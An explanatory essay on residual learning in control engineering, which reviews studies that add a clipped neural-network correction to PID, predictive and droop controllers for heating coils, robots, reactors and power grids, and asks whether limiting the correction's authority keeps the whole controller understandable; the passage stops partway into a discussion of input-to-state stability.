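# Residual learning on top of classical controllers as a way to bound opacity

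## Classical controllers, learned corrections and the argument for combining them

A residual controller adds the output of a learned model, usually a neural network, to the output of a conventional controller that engineers designed by hand, and sends the sum to the equipment. Researchers have built such controllers for robot arms, heating systems, car engines and drones. Many of these designs let the learned model change the final command only slightly. Some engineers see this limit as a way to use machine learning in physical equipment while still understanding what the equipment will do.

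The base controller is the trusted, hand-designed part, and the correction is what the learned part contributes to the command. Papers usually call the correction the residual, but in fault diagnosis that word means the difference between a model's predictions and the equipment's sensor readings, so "correction" is less ambiguous.

### Feedback and the heating valve

In some heating systems, a coil of hot-water pipe warms the air blowing into a room, and a motorised valve sets how much hot water flows through the coil. The building's operator chooses a target air temperature, called the setpoint, and a sensor measures the actual temperature. The controller subtracts this measurement from the setpoint to get the error, then uses the error to compute a command, here a valve opening between 0 and 100%. The valve moves, the air temperature changes, and a few seconds later the controller repeats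 the calculation with a new measurement.

This circular arrangement is feedback. Engineers call the equipment under control the plant, and they call the plant and its controllers together the closed loop. A loop can go wrong even when every part works. Hot water takes time to warm the coil, so a controller that keeps opening the valve while it waits will overshoot the setpoint, then close the valve too far, and may keep oscillating. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, calls a loop stable if, with the setpoint held constant, its signals stay finite and settle towards fixed values. He puts stability ahead of performance in design because an unstable plant can damage itself or injure people.

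The commonest feedback controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Its command is a sum of three terms:

command = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of the error

The three constants are the gains, and an engineer tunes them. Suppose the setpoint is 30 °C and the air leaves the coil at 26 °C, so the error is 4 degrees. With a proportional gain of 5 percentage points per degree, the first term contributes 20 points of valve opening. If the error accumulated over the past few minutes contributes another 30 points, and the temperature is steady so the derivative term is zero, the command is 50%. The proportional term alone would usually leave the air somewhat too cold, because it holds the valve open only while some error remains. The accumulating term, or integral action, removes steady offsets because it keeps growing until the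 error is gone. Many heating controllers omit the derivative term and are called PI controllers.

Engineers can read a PID controller in the sense that they can fully explain its output. If a valve stands at 50%, for example, they can attribute 20 points to the present error and 30 to past error. But a readable controller can still perform poorly. In *Adaptive Control of HVAC Processes Using Predictive Neural Networks* (1993), Curtiss, Kreider and Brandemuehl described a hot-water coil in a full-scale laboratory where airflow and water temperature varied so much that a given set of gains worked adequately under some conditions and lost control under others. They chose compromise gains by trial and error. In their simulation of the coil, no single proportional gain worked well over the whole range: 0.1 made the response sluggish, 1.0 overshot after the first setpoint change, 2.0 settled at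 low setpoints but oscillated at high ones, and higher gains made the loop unstable.

A model predictive controller uses a model of the plant to predict the results of possible commands over future time steps, and sends the command whose predicted result comes closest to the setpoint. At the next time step it discards the rest of the plan and repeats the search with new measurements. Curtiss and his co-authors had their controllers predict 15 steps ahead, about three minutes. When the model consists of equations that engineers wrote, they can inspect the equations, the predicted path and the goal of the search to reconstruct why the controller chose one command over another. When the model is a neural network, as it was in the 1993 work, this part of the controller is much harder to inspect.

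Rule-based controllers are simpler still. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (Mason and Grijalva, 2019) gives the example of a household thermostat, which switches the heating on or off when the room crosses a temperature that the user has set. A larger building may have hundreds of such rules, with schedules and exceptions, but a technician can read and check each one. The drawback is that someone has to set every threshold by hand, and these thresholds do not necessarily minimise the energy bill.

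### Why a learned controller is hard to explain

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, distinguishes families of controller mainly by whether their knowledge of the plant is held in a fixed schedule, three hand-tuned gains, an explicit model, or a learned policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and a learned policy is produced by training rather than written by an engineer.

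Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a learned controller. A program, called the agent, observes the state of the plant, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. For a heating system, the reward usually combines energy cost and comfort. Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward, including reward that arrives well after the action that led to it. The agent doesn't need a physical model of the plant or the right answer for each situation. Mason and Grijalva found that most studies applying reinforcement learning to heating and cooling reported energy savings of around 10% over rule-based control.

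This kind of learning involves making mistakes, which can damage a real plant. Kretchmar gives the example of a helicopter rotor, where an agent starting with no knowledge might crash thousands of helicopters before finding a policy that keeps one in the air.

The other difficulty is the neural network that normally holds the policy. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, transforms the total and passes it on. Training sets the weights. The networks that Silver, Allen and colleagues trained in *Residual Policy Learning* (2018) to steer simulated robot arms had three layers of 256 units. They were small by current standards, yet had more than 130,000 weights between those layers. An engineer can inspect every weight and trace the arithmetic that produces every command. But a single weight does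 not stand for anything like "points of valve opening per degree", and a technician cannot learn from a list of the multiplications behind a command of 58% what about the room called for 58%. It is also hard to say what the network would have done if the room had been two degrees colder without running it. Kretchmar made a related complaint from control theory that mathematical analysis of a neural controller's behaviour over time was mostly intractable, so engineers could not establish that it was stable. Industry wanted guarantees, and so left such controllers largely to academic experiments.

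### Adding a limited correction

The residual form keeps the base controller running and adds the network's output to its command:

command = base(state) + clip(correction(state))

The state is whatever the sensors and the controller's memory supply at that moment. The clip is an operation that cuts the correction back to a permitted size. If the network's output lies within the limit, the clip passes it on unchanged, and if the output is larger, the clip replaces it with the limit. How far the correction may move the final command is its authority, which engineers state either in the actuator's own units or as a share of its range. (An actuator is the device that acts on the plant, in this case the motorised valve.)

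In the valve example, the base controller computes an opening of 50% and the network outputs a correction of +8 points. The clip limits the correction to +5, so the valve goes to 55%. If the network had output −12 points, the clip would have limited the correction to −5 and the valve would have gone to 45%. The command at this instant therefore lies between 45% and 55%, whatever the network computes. The correction has an authority of 5 points either way, or 5% of the valve's range.

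The permitted band moves with the base command. If that command rises to 70% a minute later, the valve may open anywhere from 65% to 75%. The clip therefore limits only how far the final command can depart from the base command at each moment. The valve's physical stops limit the opening, so a base command of 98% plus a correction of 5 points still gives 100%. A signal held at its limit is saturated. In this example, the valve opening at 100% and the correction at 5 points are both saturated.

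Engineers cite two features of this form in its favor. First, the base command and the correction stay separate until they are added, so an engineer can log both and see afterwards how much each contributed. Second, setting the correction to zero leaves the complete, working controller that ran the plant before anybody added a network, so engineers can fall back on it when something looks wrong.

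### Where the method came from and what it was for

The idea of adding a learned correction to a classical controller predates the term "residual learning". Curtiss and his colleagues had used neural networks in place of the PID loop. A few years later, a group at Colorado State University kept the loop and added a network beside it. In their patent application, *Combined proportional plus integral (PI) and neural network (nN) controller*, Hittle, Anderson and colleagues (2003) describe experiments from 1996 to 1998 in which they added a learning agent's output directly to that of a PI controller for a heating coil. Mason and Grijalva count the 1996 work as the first use of reinforcement learning in heating and cooling control.

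Kretchmar, who worked with the same group, gave two reasons for keeping the conventional controller. If the network failed, operators could turn it off without greatly affecting the system. A network that only makes small adjustments also starts from the performance of a good controller, whereas one that runs the plant alone performs very poorly at first and needs long training to catch up.

The current name dates from December 2018, when two groups published the method independently. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, worked on factory robots at Siemens and the University of California, Berkeley. Conventional controllers move a robot arm along a path very well but do badly once the arm touches things, because contact and friction are hard to model. Reinforcement learning can handle contact, but it needs a lot of trial and error,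 some of it dangerous around hardware. The group therefore divided the task. Their robot had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over, and they wrote the reward as one term for the arm's movement and another for the state of the blocks. A hand-designed controller, which received only the robot's own state, handled the first term. A network that also received the positions of the blocks learned a correction for the second in about three hours of training on the physical robot.

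Silver and colleagues at MIT, working in simulation, set out the general form, which adds a learned function to any existing policy. They pointed out that the base controller can be a black box during training. Changing the network's weights changes the sum in the same way whatever the base controller computes, so standard training methods apply even when the base controller is made of rules or search and cannot be differentiated. For the network, the base controller is in effect part of the plant, and training has to find good actions for an arm that is already being pushed roughly the right way.

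They also set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so that the robot begins by doing exactly what the base controller would do. In several tasks, performance still fell below the base controller's at first and then recovered. The group traced the drop to poor early estimates from the critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is. They added a warm-up period in which only the critic learns, and lengthening it made the drop smaller.

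The experiments measured success rate and the amount of data needed to reach it. In one task, a base controller tuned for a block with ordinary friction had to push one about five times more slippery. It often shoved the block off the table and succeeded in about 45% of trials, but adding a learned correction raised success to essentially 100%. In a second task, the base controller's gains were deliberately set too high, so the arm oscillated and failed about half the time. A learned correction brought success to nearly 100% after roughly a million simulated steps, about a tenth of what learning from scratch required. In a third task, the robot had to drag a block with a hook while its sensor readings carried random noise. The base controller succeeded in about 15% of trials and the combination in about 80%, while learning from scratch made no progress.

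To find the source of the gain, the group also trained networks that used the base controller only to suggest actions during training, without adding its output to their own. These generally did better than networks trained from scratch but worse than the residual form. Better exploration therefore explained part of the advantage. The group attributed the rest to the favourable starting point and to the remaining problem probably being easier to learn.

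Both groups wanted better performance from less data, and Johannink and colleagues also wanted safer exploration on real machines. Neither gave readability as a reason for the design. Their formulas do not clip the correction, and Silver and colleagues accepted base controllers so weak that their outputs served only as "hints" for exploration. Much of the later literature recommends the method for the same reasons. *Residual MPC* (2025), which adds a learned correction to a model predictive controller for walking robots, cites faster convergence, better use of data and higher final performance. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) cites efficient training and safety during exploration.

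### From faster learning to bounded opacity

Later papers each made part of the claim that residual learning makes a controller easier to understand. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues, 2026) makes it for car engines. The base controller is a map, a lookup table that a diesel engine's control unit uses to decide how much air each combustion cycle should get. The group regards neural networks as only partially interpretable and hard to trace in operation, which makes them awkward to put in a production car. They argue that residual learning is safer and "more explainable" because exploration always stays close to a proven controller. For the same reason, they left stability out of the reward, reasoning that small corrections were unlikely to stall the engine. But much of the explainability they promise comes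 from removing the network after training, so it doesn't extend to controllers that keep their networks running. They read off the network's corrections at the map's grid points, add them permanently to the table, and discard the network. The car ends up with an ordinary map, slightly less precise than the network was.

Other recent work does keep the network running. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) uses a learned component to adjust the commands that a drone's autopilot receives. The component chooses from a finite set of bounded changes, and only the autopilot moves the control surfaces. The paper calls the added learning "finite and auditable", and the design includes a fallback. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) blends a learned steering command with one from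 a model predictive controller instead of adding a correction. It describes the model-based share as interpretable and deterministic, and notes that a monitor could reduce the learned share when conditions leave the range of the training data.

Other papers focus on limiting the learned correction. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) sends all adaptation through a separate channel of limited authority, so that changes stay within a bounded distance of the existing controller, which in this case is itself a learned policy. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) derives a limit that varies with the state of a robot arm and preserves the base controller's stability margin under any network output. It also criticizes earlier designs in which both parts pursue the same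 goal at once, because nothing then shows where the network helps the base controller and where it interferes. It instead gives the network only the disturbances that the base controller does not already handle.

Together these claims suggest an argument about opacity, meaning the degree to which people cannot tell what a controller can do, why it did something, or how its parts interact. A neural network that runs a plant alone is opaque in all these respects. The hope is that the same network, confined to a small correction, can make the whole controller only slightly opaque. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

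1. People understand the base controller. They can work out what it will do in a given situation, and why.
2. The correction has limited authority. Whatever the network computes, the final command can depart from the base command only by a known amount.
3. The behaviour of the plant therefore stays near the behaviour that the base controller alone would produce.
4. When something fails, engineers can trace the failure to the base controller or to the correction.
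5. The base controller governs the hard cases, or can take over in them. A hard case is a situation that the base controller handles badly, that lies outside the training data, or that is close to a limit where small errors matter.

The conclusion is that the opacity of the whole controller is bounded. Although nobody can explain the network, people can predict what the controller will do to within a small margin, explain its failures and rely on the base controller in critical situations.

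## Where the correction enters and how large it is

The first two premises, that people understand the base controller and that the correction has limited authority, concern the design, so engineers can check them before they switch anything on. Whether they hold depends a good deal on where the learned part attaches. In the heating example, the network adds points of valve opening to the PI controller's command. It could instead shift the target temperature, change the PI controller's gains, or adjust the model inside a predictive controller, and a "5% limit" would mean something different in each case.

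Adding a correction to a running controller's command is not a standard option in building control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* sorts learned controllers into four classes: those that set the gains of an existing loop, those that replace the loop's controller, those that work with a predictive controller, and those that choose setpoints. None of these classes includes such a correction.

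### What an engineer can read at each attachment point

A correction added to the controller's command is the easiest kind to read, because the log and the limit both give it in points of valve opening. The log does not show why the network produced a particular correction, such as 5 points.

Many controllers process a command before the actuator receives it, so it matters whether the correction is added before or after that processing. *SwingRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hoisting rig on which a robot lowers a block, hanging from four cables, onto four upright steel pins. The base controller computes a target velocity, and the network adds its correction to that target. A shared processing step then caps the speed, smooths it, and allows descent only if the block is well enough aligned. The correction therefore cannot bypass the alignment check. Its vertical part is also smaller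 than the normal descent speed, so it can slow or speed up the descent but cannot turn it into a lift. An operator can understand both restrictions without knowing anything about the network.

The drawback is that the final command is no longer simply the sum of the base target and the correction. Suppose the cap is 0.25 metres per second, the base target is 0.30 and the correction is −0.04. The cap reduces the sum from 0.26 to 0.25, but it would also have reduced the base target alone to 0.25, so the correction has no effect. To find a correction's actual effect, an engineer has to run the processing step with and without it and compare the results. Wang and colleagues already compute the result without the correction, because the network receives it as an input.

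With a learned setpoint, the network chooses the target and the unchanged base controller works out how far to open the valve to reach it. The building needs only a setpoint that software can write to, the network can act far less often than the control loop below it, and a comfort band can limit the network's choices. A technician can also judge whether a target of 31 °C is reasonable, which nobody can do for a 5-point correction to the valve opening.

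But limiting the correction to the setpoint does not limit how far the valve moves. If the network raises the target from 30 to 31 °C, the PI controller with a gain of 5 points per degree opens the valve by 5 points at once. Integral action then keeps opening it until the air reaches 31 °C, however many points that takes. If the network instead adds a constant 5 points at the valve, the air warms slightly, the accumulated error shrinks, and the PI controller lowers its own output by 5 points. The air returns to 30 °C as long as the valve has room to move. The base controller therefore carries out a steady correction to its setpoint in full but eventually cancels one to its command.

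Learning can also correct the model inside a predictive controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Zhang and Li in which a learning agent keeps updating the model's parameters as the plant changes, for instance as a catalyst wears out. This is probably the most readable arrangement, because catalyst activity is a physical quantity that chemists can check, the goal and constraints stay as engineers wrote them, and anybody can compare the predicted path with the measured one.

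The size of the correction is much harder to state, because a limit on a model parameter gives no simple limit on the command. The controller uses the model to search for a plan, and if two plans score almost equally, a tiny change in the model can switch it from one to the other. A heating system might switch from "heat now" to "wait for the cheap tariff" because an estimate of the building's heat loss moved by 1%.

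### Learned gains in a chemical reactor

Changing the gains looks like the mildest intervention, and technicians already do it. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, they commonly raise the proportional gain until the loop oscillates, then reduce it to about half that value. The review calls learned tuning the least invasive of its four classes because the network needs only the loop's existing measurements and never commands an actuator directly.

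Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, went further by letting a network reset the gains at every time step. They simulated a stirred tank in which a chemical A turns into a useful product B, which then turns into an unwanted C. One PID loop regulates the concentration of B through the temperature of a jacket around the tank, and another regulates the volume through the inlet flow. A small network, with three layers of 16 units, receives recent measurements and setpoints and outputs the gains for both loops. The ordinary PID formula then computes the commands. They used the version that computes the change in the command rather than the command itself, so that a jump in the gains does not cause a jump in the jacket temperature.

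They tested the network with the PID formula on a series of setpoints, one of which lay outside the training range. The score was a penalty for error, so 0 would be perfect. This network scored −1.33, a PID controller with fixed, optimised gains −1.77, and a larger network that commanded the reactor directly −2.08. The group called the advantage over fixed gains marginal and thought that over-tuning of the fixed controller might explain it. When the feed composition changed undetected by any sensor, the learned gains again beat the direct network, −1.38 to −1.76, because the PID formula responds to measured error whatever its cause.

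A harder test used a setpoint near the highest concentration of B that the reactor can reach. Heating the jacket produces more B over most of the temperature range, but above about 390 K the second reaction speeds up and consumes B, so further heating reduces the amount of B. In this region, a controller with a large positive gain responds to a shortage of B by heating, which destroys more B and leads to more heating. Both the fixed controller and the one with learned gains became unstable, scoring −6.81 and −4.04 respectively. The network could output any proportional gain from −5 to 25, a range that included a suitable value, but the gain stayed large and positive. After the group extended the training to cover this region, the network reduced the gain and the score improved to −2.07.

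Bloor and colleagues say their method preserves the interpretability of PID control, and in one sense it does. An engineer looking at the record of the failure can see the gain, the error and the resulting command, and can tell that the gain was wrong for that temperature. A network that commanded the jacket directly would reveal less. But the engineer could not have known beforehand which gain the network would choose near the peak, because people don't understand how the network chooses gains.

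The limit is also weaker than it looks. At a given error, the proportional part of the command change lies between −5 and 25 times the latest change in the error, so the permitted band widens when the error moves quickly, which is when the plant is furthest from settled. The band also includes negative gains, which push the concentration the wrong way over most of the reactor's range. Excluding them would have been difficult because the reactor may need a negative gain near its peak. The review of building control suggests confining learned gains to a set that keeps the loop stable. For this reactor, the designers would need to know how that set changes with the operating point.

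### Colorado State's heating coil

The claim that a combined controller is readable is older than the phrase "residual learning". Anderson, Hittle and Young, of the Colorado State group whose heating experiments began in the 1990s, summarised the group's work in undated slides titled *Robust Learning Control with Application to HVAC Systems*. Their laboratory rig passed air over a hot-water coil, with variable airflow, a box that mixed fresh and returning air, and an electric water heater. They tuned the PI controller for the condition where the valve most strongly affects temperature. This cautious tuning avoids oscillation but leaves the controller slow in other conditions.

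They then added a network's output to the PI controller's command. The design differs from others in using only steady-state training data. Some of the data came from a physical model of the coil, adjusted to measurements, and some from the rig, where the group waited for the PI controller to settle and recorded the result. The network learned which valve command holds a given air temperature under given conditions. When the setpoint changes, the network immediately moves the valve to roughly the right position, and the PI controller removes the remaining error.

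The slides list among the advantages that the combined controller is "comparatively easy to understand". They report settling times and responses to disturbances, but no test of anybody's understanding. Still, there is a good case for the claim. Suppose that holding 30 °C needs a valve opening of 50% and the network outputs 46%. Once the temperature has settled, the error is zero and the proportional term with it, so the accumulated term must be supplying the missing 4 points. The PI controller's memory is then a direct reading of how wrong the network is. A technician who sees 4 points there has little to worry about, and one who sees 25 knows that the network no longer fits the coil. (The reading works only after the loop has settled. While the temperature is still moving, the accumulated term mixes the network's error with the history of the disturbance.)

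The controller is easy to understand because the network predicts a quantity that engineers can define and check. This doesn't require the correction to be small. The formula in the slides doesn't clip it, and in the example the network supplies 46 of the 50 points and the PI controller supplies the rest.

The same slides describe a second design, in which a reinforcement learning agent runs in parallel with the controller and learns from the size of the temperature error. As in the first design, the learned output is added to the controller's and the plant is of the same kind, but the agent's output is much harder to interpret. Its correct value at a given moment can't be measured, because the agent may be giving up a little accuracy now for more accuracy later. The agent improved control, but nothing guaranteed stability while it learned, so Anderson and colleagues developed a method for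 keeping its weights within regions they had verified as stable.

### The water tank

*Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren, 2023) reports a water-tank experiment in which the base controller mattered mainly because learning failed without it. The laboratory equipment, at Uppsala University, was two small tanks, one above the other. A pump filled the upper tank, which drained through a hole into the lower one, and the lower tank also drained. Every two seconds the controller set the pump voltage, from 0 to 10 volts, to hold the water in the lower tank at a chosen level.

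A network trained on its own soon settled on running the pump at full voltage constantly. Reinforcement learning finds improvements by adding small random variations to its commands and observing what changes. With the pump at its maximum and the tanks full, these variations changed almost nothing, so the new data contained nothing to learn from. The policies after 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 samples behaved identically, and all of them failed. In simulation, the same method needed 20,000 to 25,000 samples just to match a crude conventional controller. The laboratory run ended before reaching that many samples, so it does not prove that the network would have stayed stuck.

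The group then trained a network on top of a proportional controller that they had deliberately left poorly tuned. The controller commanded 5 volts plus or minus 2 volts per unit of error, which was enough to move the water in the right direction whenever the setpoint changed, so the network had informative data from the start. The combination improved steadily and tracked a range of levels after 15,000 samples. It avoided the early drop in performance that Silver and colleagues had seen, perhaps because the training method limits how far each update can change the policy. Zhang and his co-authors stress that a PID controller could run these tanks well, and that they chose an easy plant to show how badly plain learning can do on one.

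This base controller satisfies the first premise about as well as any could, because anyone can work out what "5 volts plus 2 volts per unit of error" will do. But the correction is limited only by the pump's range, and Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the network can eventually cancel out the base controller if the data show that it is no longer useful. That makes sense for getting the best possible control, but it defeats the purpose of bounding opacity. A network that has learned to subtract the base command and add its own is running the plant alone, even though the block diagram still shows an easily understood proportional controller. A limit of, say, 1 volt would prevent this, because the base command often moves by more than that.

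### Voltage control on simulated grids

The most careful study of correction size comes from power grids. Customers' equipment needs a fairly constant voltage, and *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) gives the usual aim as staying within 5% of the nominal value while losing as little power as possible in the lines. One way to adjust the voltage, called volt-var control, is to change the reactive power, which comes from the part of an alternating current that is out of step with the voltage. Reactive power delivers no net energy, but it raises or lowers the voltage along the line. The inverters that connect solar panels to the grid can supply or absorb it, and engineers measure it in megavars.

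The classical method is a droop rule. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) gives one version:

next reactive power = present reactive power − K × (voltage − 1)

Voltage here is a fraction of the nominal value. With K at 10 megavars, an inverter that measures 0.97 supplies 0.3 megavars more at the next step. The rule needs only a local measurement and is as readable as a PI controller, but it acts only after the voltage has moved. It can still be hard to beat. In a comparison without vehicle constraints, *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) found that average voltage on a lightly loaded feeder was 0.989 with a learned agent and 0.987 with a droop rule. Each had 6 hours below 0.95, compared with 13 in the baseline. Under heavy loading, all three had 17 such hours.

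Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, used a stronger base controller. It uses a mathematical model of the whole network to choose each device's reactive power, aiming to minimise losses while keeping voltages in range. Its choices would be the best possible if the model were accurate, but grid operators seldom have an accurate model. The group therefore gave the controller line resistances and reactances that were 1.5 times the true values in two of their simulated test networks and 1.3 times in the third. The networks had 33, 69 and 118 buses, the points where lines and customers connect.

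At each step, the optimiser computes a setting for each device from the faulty model. A neural network receives these settings and the state of the grid, and outputs a correction for each device. The form of its last layer keeps every correction inside a fixed interval, which limits how far the network can change the optimiser's settings. The controller adds each correction to its setting, then clips the sum to what the device can physically deliver.

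The group set the last layer's initial weights close to zero, between −0.001 and 0.001, much as Silver and colleagues had done. They also delayed training until the tenth simulated day to avoid fitting the network to too little data. For those ten days the combination performed about as well as the optimiser alone, while a network learning from scratch did much worse.

For training, the controller stores the correction as the network produced it, before the clip. Take a device with a limit of 2 megavars, a base setting of 1.8 and a correction of +0.6. The sum is 2.4, so the device delivers 2.0. The correction added only 0.2, but the training data contain 0.6. This works for training because the learning algorithm can treat the clip as part of the grid and learn that any correction above 0.2 has the same result at that base setting. But an engineer who took the stored 0.6 as the network's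 effect on the grid would overstate that effect by a factor of three, so a useful log also includes the executed command.

Liu and colleagues then varied the correction's authority by training ten versions for each grid, with the width of the correction's interval running from 0.1 to 1.0 times the device's full range. The reward peaked at a width of about 0.6 on the 33- and 69-bus networks and about 0.3 on the 118-bus network. The interval extends equally in both directions, so at these peaks the correction could move a device either way by about 30% of its range on the smaller grids and 15% on the largest. For a device that can supply or absorb up to 2 megavars, that is about 1.2 or 0.6 megavars each way.

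Two effects explain the peak. If the interval is too narrow, the best setting lies outside it and training cannot reach it. If it is too wide, the critic has to be accurate over a larger space, and the network has more bad options to try before it finds good ones. The group measured larger critic errors with wider intervals. They also mention earlier residual designs in which the interval was twice the actuator's full range, so the correction could turn any base command into any other and had no effective limit.

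The group measured how far each method's reward fell short of what the optimiser achieves with an accurate model. With an interval of half the range, the combination reduced this shortfall by 44%, 50% and 75% on the three grids compared with learning from scratch. (The paper says "to" these percentages, but its breakdown shows that "by" is correct.) Learning a correction instead of the whole command, with an interval as wide as the full range, accounted for 28, 15 and 55 percentage points of the reduction. Narrowing the interval to half the range contributed another 16, 34 and 20. So limiting the correction's authority improved the controller's performance, which was the group's only reason for the limit, and may also have made the controller more readable.

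Volt-var control is a favourable case for this kind of result. In the group's formulation, each setting affects only the present step, because inverters respond quickly and one step's choice does not constrain the next. A bad correction therefore wastes some power in a single step, whereas in a heating coil or an aircraft its effects carry over into later steps.

Because the best interval isn't known in advance, the group proposed a second round of correction, which they call boosting. They freeze the trained controller, use its output as the new base command, and train another network to correct it within a narrower interval. They suggest 0.4 to 0.6 of the range for the first correction and 0.1 to 0.3 for the second, and expect no more than two or three rounds to be worthwhile. With intervals of 0.5 and 0.2, the shortfall was 81%, 80% and 78% smaller than with learning from scratch.

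Boosting improves the controller but undermines both premises. The second network can move a device by only 10% of its range, but the base command it adjusts already includes a correction of up to 25% from the first network, so the device can end up 35% of its range from what the optimiser computed. An engineer also now has to run a neural network to find out what the "base controller" would do in a given situation. Describing the result as "a trusted controller with a 10% correction" would be misleading, because that describes only the last layer.

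The optimiser's only defect was a set of wrong line parameters. Using learning to estimate those parameters would have been easier to interpret, because engineers could have compared the estimates with the cables in the ground. The added correction compensates for the wrong parameters without identifying them.

### What has run outside a simulator

The field evidence comes from buildings, though it concerns other attachment points. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) compares a learned controller with a predictive controller, each run for one month in an occupied house in a cold climate. Both adjusted the thermostat setpoint of a heat pump. The researchers estimated that the learned controller would take about a third less engineering effort in another house, but they had trouble starting it safely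 and dealing with differences between its model and the real house.

The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (November 2026) describes another trial, by Silvestri and colleagues, in which a learned agent ran the cooling of a real building for two months. It held temperatures 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The trial compared the agent with the rule-based controller rather than adding it to one. The review cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning in buildings had tested in a real building. The review also warns that when two controllers run in different months, the weather and the occupants differ too, so the result is hard to attribute to the controller.

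Added corrections have got as far as laboratory equipment: the Colorado State coil, the Uppsala tanks, and the hoisting rig, where SwingRL seated the block in 18 of 20 attempts in a blower wind of about 7 metres per second. The volt-var and chemical reactor results come from simulation. Bloor and colleagues note that researchers in chemical process control usually train on simulated plants for safety reasons. In the 2025 survey, they describe hybrids that tune PID loops, set schedules for a predictive controller or update its model, and argue that industry will need some kind of hybrid because standard reinforcement learning does not by itself provide stability or remove steady offsets. Utilities and plant operators may run added corrections about which little is public.

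### How small useful corrections are

A bounded correction should be easiest to keep small when the PID controller it corrects is already very good. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, tested this in simulation on three families of plants: a linear oscillator, a nonlinear one, and a plant whose input saturates. They first tuned a PID controller with at least 650 times as many simulated episodes as one network training run uses. Then they added a network of eight units, started it at zero, and trained it together with the PID controller.

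The combination lowered the cost by 3.5% on both kinds of oscillator and 1.9% on the third family. The cost was based mainly on squared error, and the average absolute error did not fall, so the network may have reduced large errors while slightly increasing small ones. In a later check, further training of the PID controller alone reproduced 30%, 22% and 87% of these already small gains, which left little for a correction to improve.

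The correction was large. The actuator ran from −2 to 2, and Félix-Arredondo and colleagues tried limits of 0.3, 1 and 2 on the network's output. A limit of 2 worked best for both oscillators, and it lets the network move the actuator from its centre to either end. On average, the correction was 1.29 times the size of the final command on the linear oscillator and equal to it on the nonlinear one. A correction larger than the final command must partly oppose the base controller or push beyond the actuator's limits, and they did not separate the two cases. If the network was opposing the base controller, the PID controller might output +1.0 and the network −1.3, so the actuator would receive −0.3. Someone who read only the PID controller's log entry would then get the direction wrong, even though the entry is correct.

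The base controller changed as well. Its proportional and integral gains moved by less than 4% in the typical run, but the settings for filtering and recovery from saturation moved by up to 29%. An engineer can read the new values, although nobody chose them. The paper also shows that when a PID controller and a network train together, the boundary between them is partly a matter of convention. In one worked example, the same controller has a proportional gain of 0.36 or 0.50, depending on whether the overlap is counted as part of the PID controller or the network.

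Expressed as shares of the actuator's range, the limits compare as follows:

| Controller | Correction can move the actuator by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 118 buses | 15% either way | Simulation, best of ten widths |
| Liu and colleagues, 33 and 69 buses | 30% either way | Simulation, best of ten widths |
| Liu and colleagues, boosted | 35% either way, both corrections together | Simulation, one setting |
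| Félix-Arredondo and colleagues, oscillators | 50% either way | Simulation, best of three limits |
| Zhang and colleagues, water tank | No limit of its own | Laboratory |
| Anderson and colleagues, heating coil | No limit in the formula | Laboratory |

In every row with a limit, the designers chose it for performance. An engineer could instead choose 5% for readability, as in the heating example, but such a tight limit can reduce performance. On all three grids, the reward was still rising at the narrowest intervals. In simulated tests of the hoisting controller, clean insertions fell from 94% in winds below 4 metres per second to 51% in winds of 6 to 8. Wang and colleagues attributed the drop to gusts stronger than the correction could counter.

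The benefit of a correction is also a poor guide to its size. In the oscillator results, a 3.5% improvement in performance came with a correction that could take over half the actuator's range in either direction. Engineers who rely on the network making only small changes to the commands therefore need to know the correction's limit in actuator units, measured from a base controller that they designed and froze before training.

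## What a limit on the correction guarantees

A limit in actuator units caps how far the correction can move the command. The third premise, that the plant will then behave much as it would under the base controller alone, is a stronger claim, and whether it is true depends on the plant. Changing a valve's opening by five percentage points may change a room's temperature by a fraction of a degree, while a similarly small push, repeated at the wrong moments, can make a crane's load swing widely. Engineers can often use control theory to calculate the effect without knowing how the network works.

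### The correction as a disturbance

Engineers already design controllers to handle disturbances, which are inputs they can't predict, such as wind on a drone or an open door in a heated building. They often know little about a disturbance except its greatest likely size. A clipped correction can be treated as a disturbance because its size is limited, even if its value is hard to predict. An engineer can therefore assume that the network produces the most harmful sequence of corrections the limit allows, and calculate how far the plant could stray.

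The calculation works if the closed loop has a property called input-to-state stability. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, defines it with an inequality:

|x(t)| ≤ the larger of β(|x(0)|, t) and γ(largest disturbance)

Here |x(t)| is the size of the error at time t. The term β depends on the initial error and fades to zero with time. The term γ grows with the largest disturbance and is zero if there is none. The error therefore ends up within a bound that depends only on the size of the largest disturbance.

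A simplified heating loop shows how this works:

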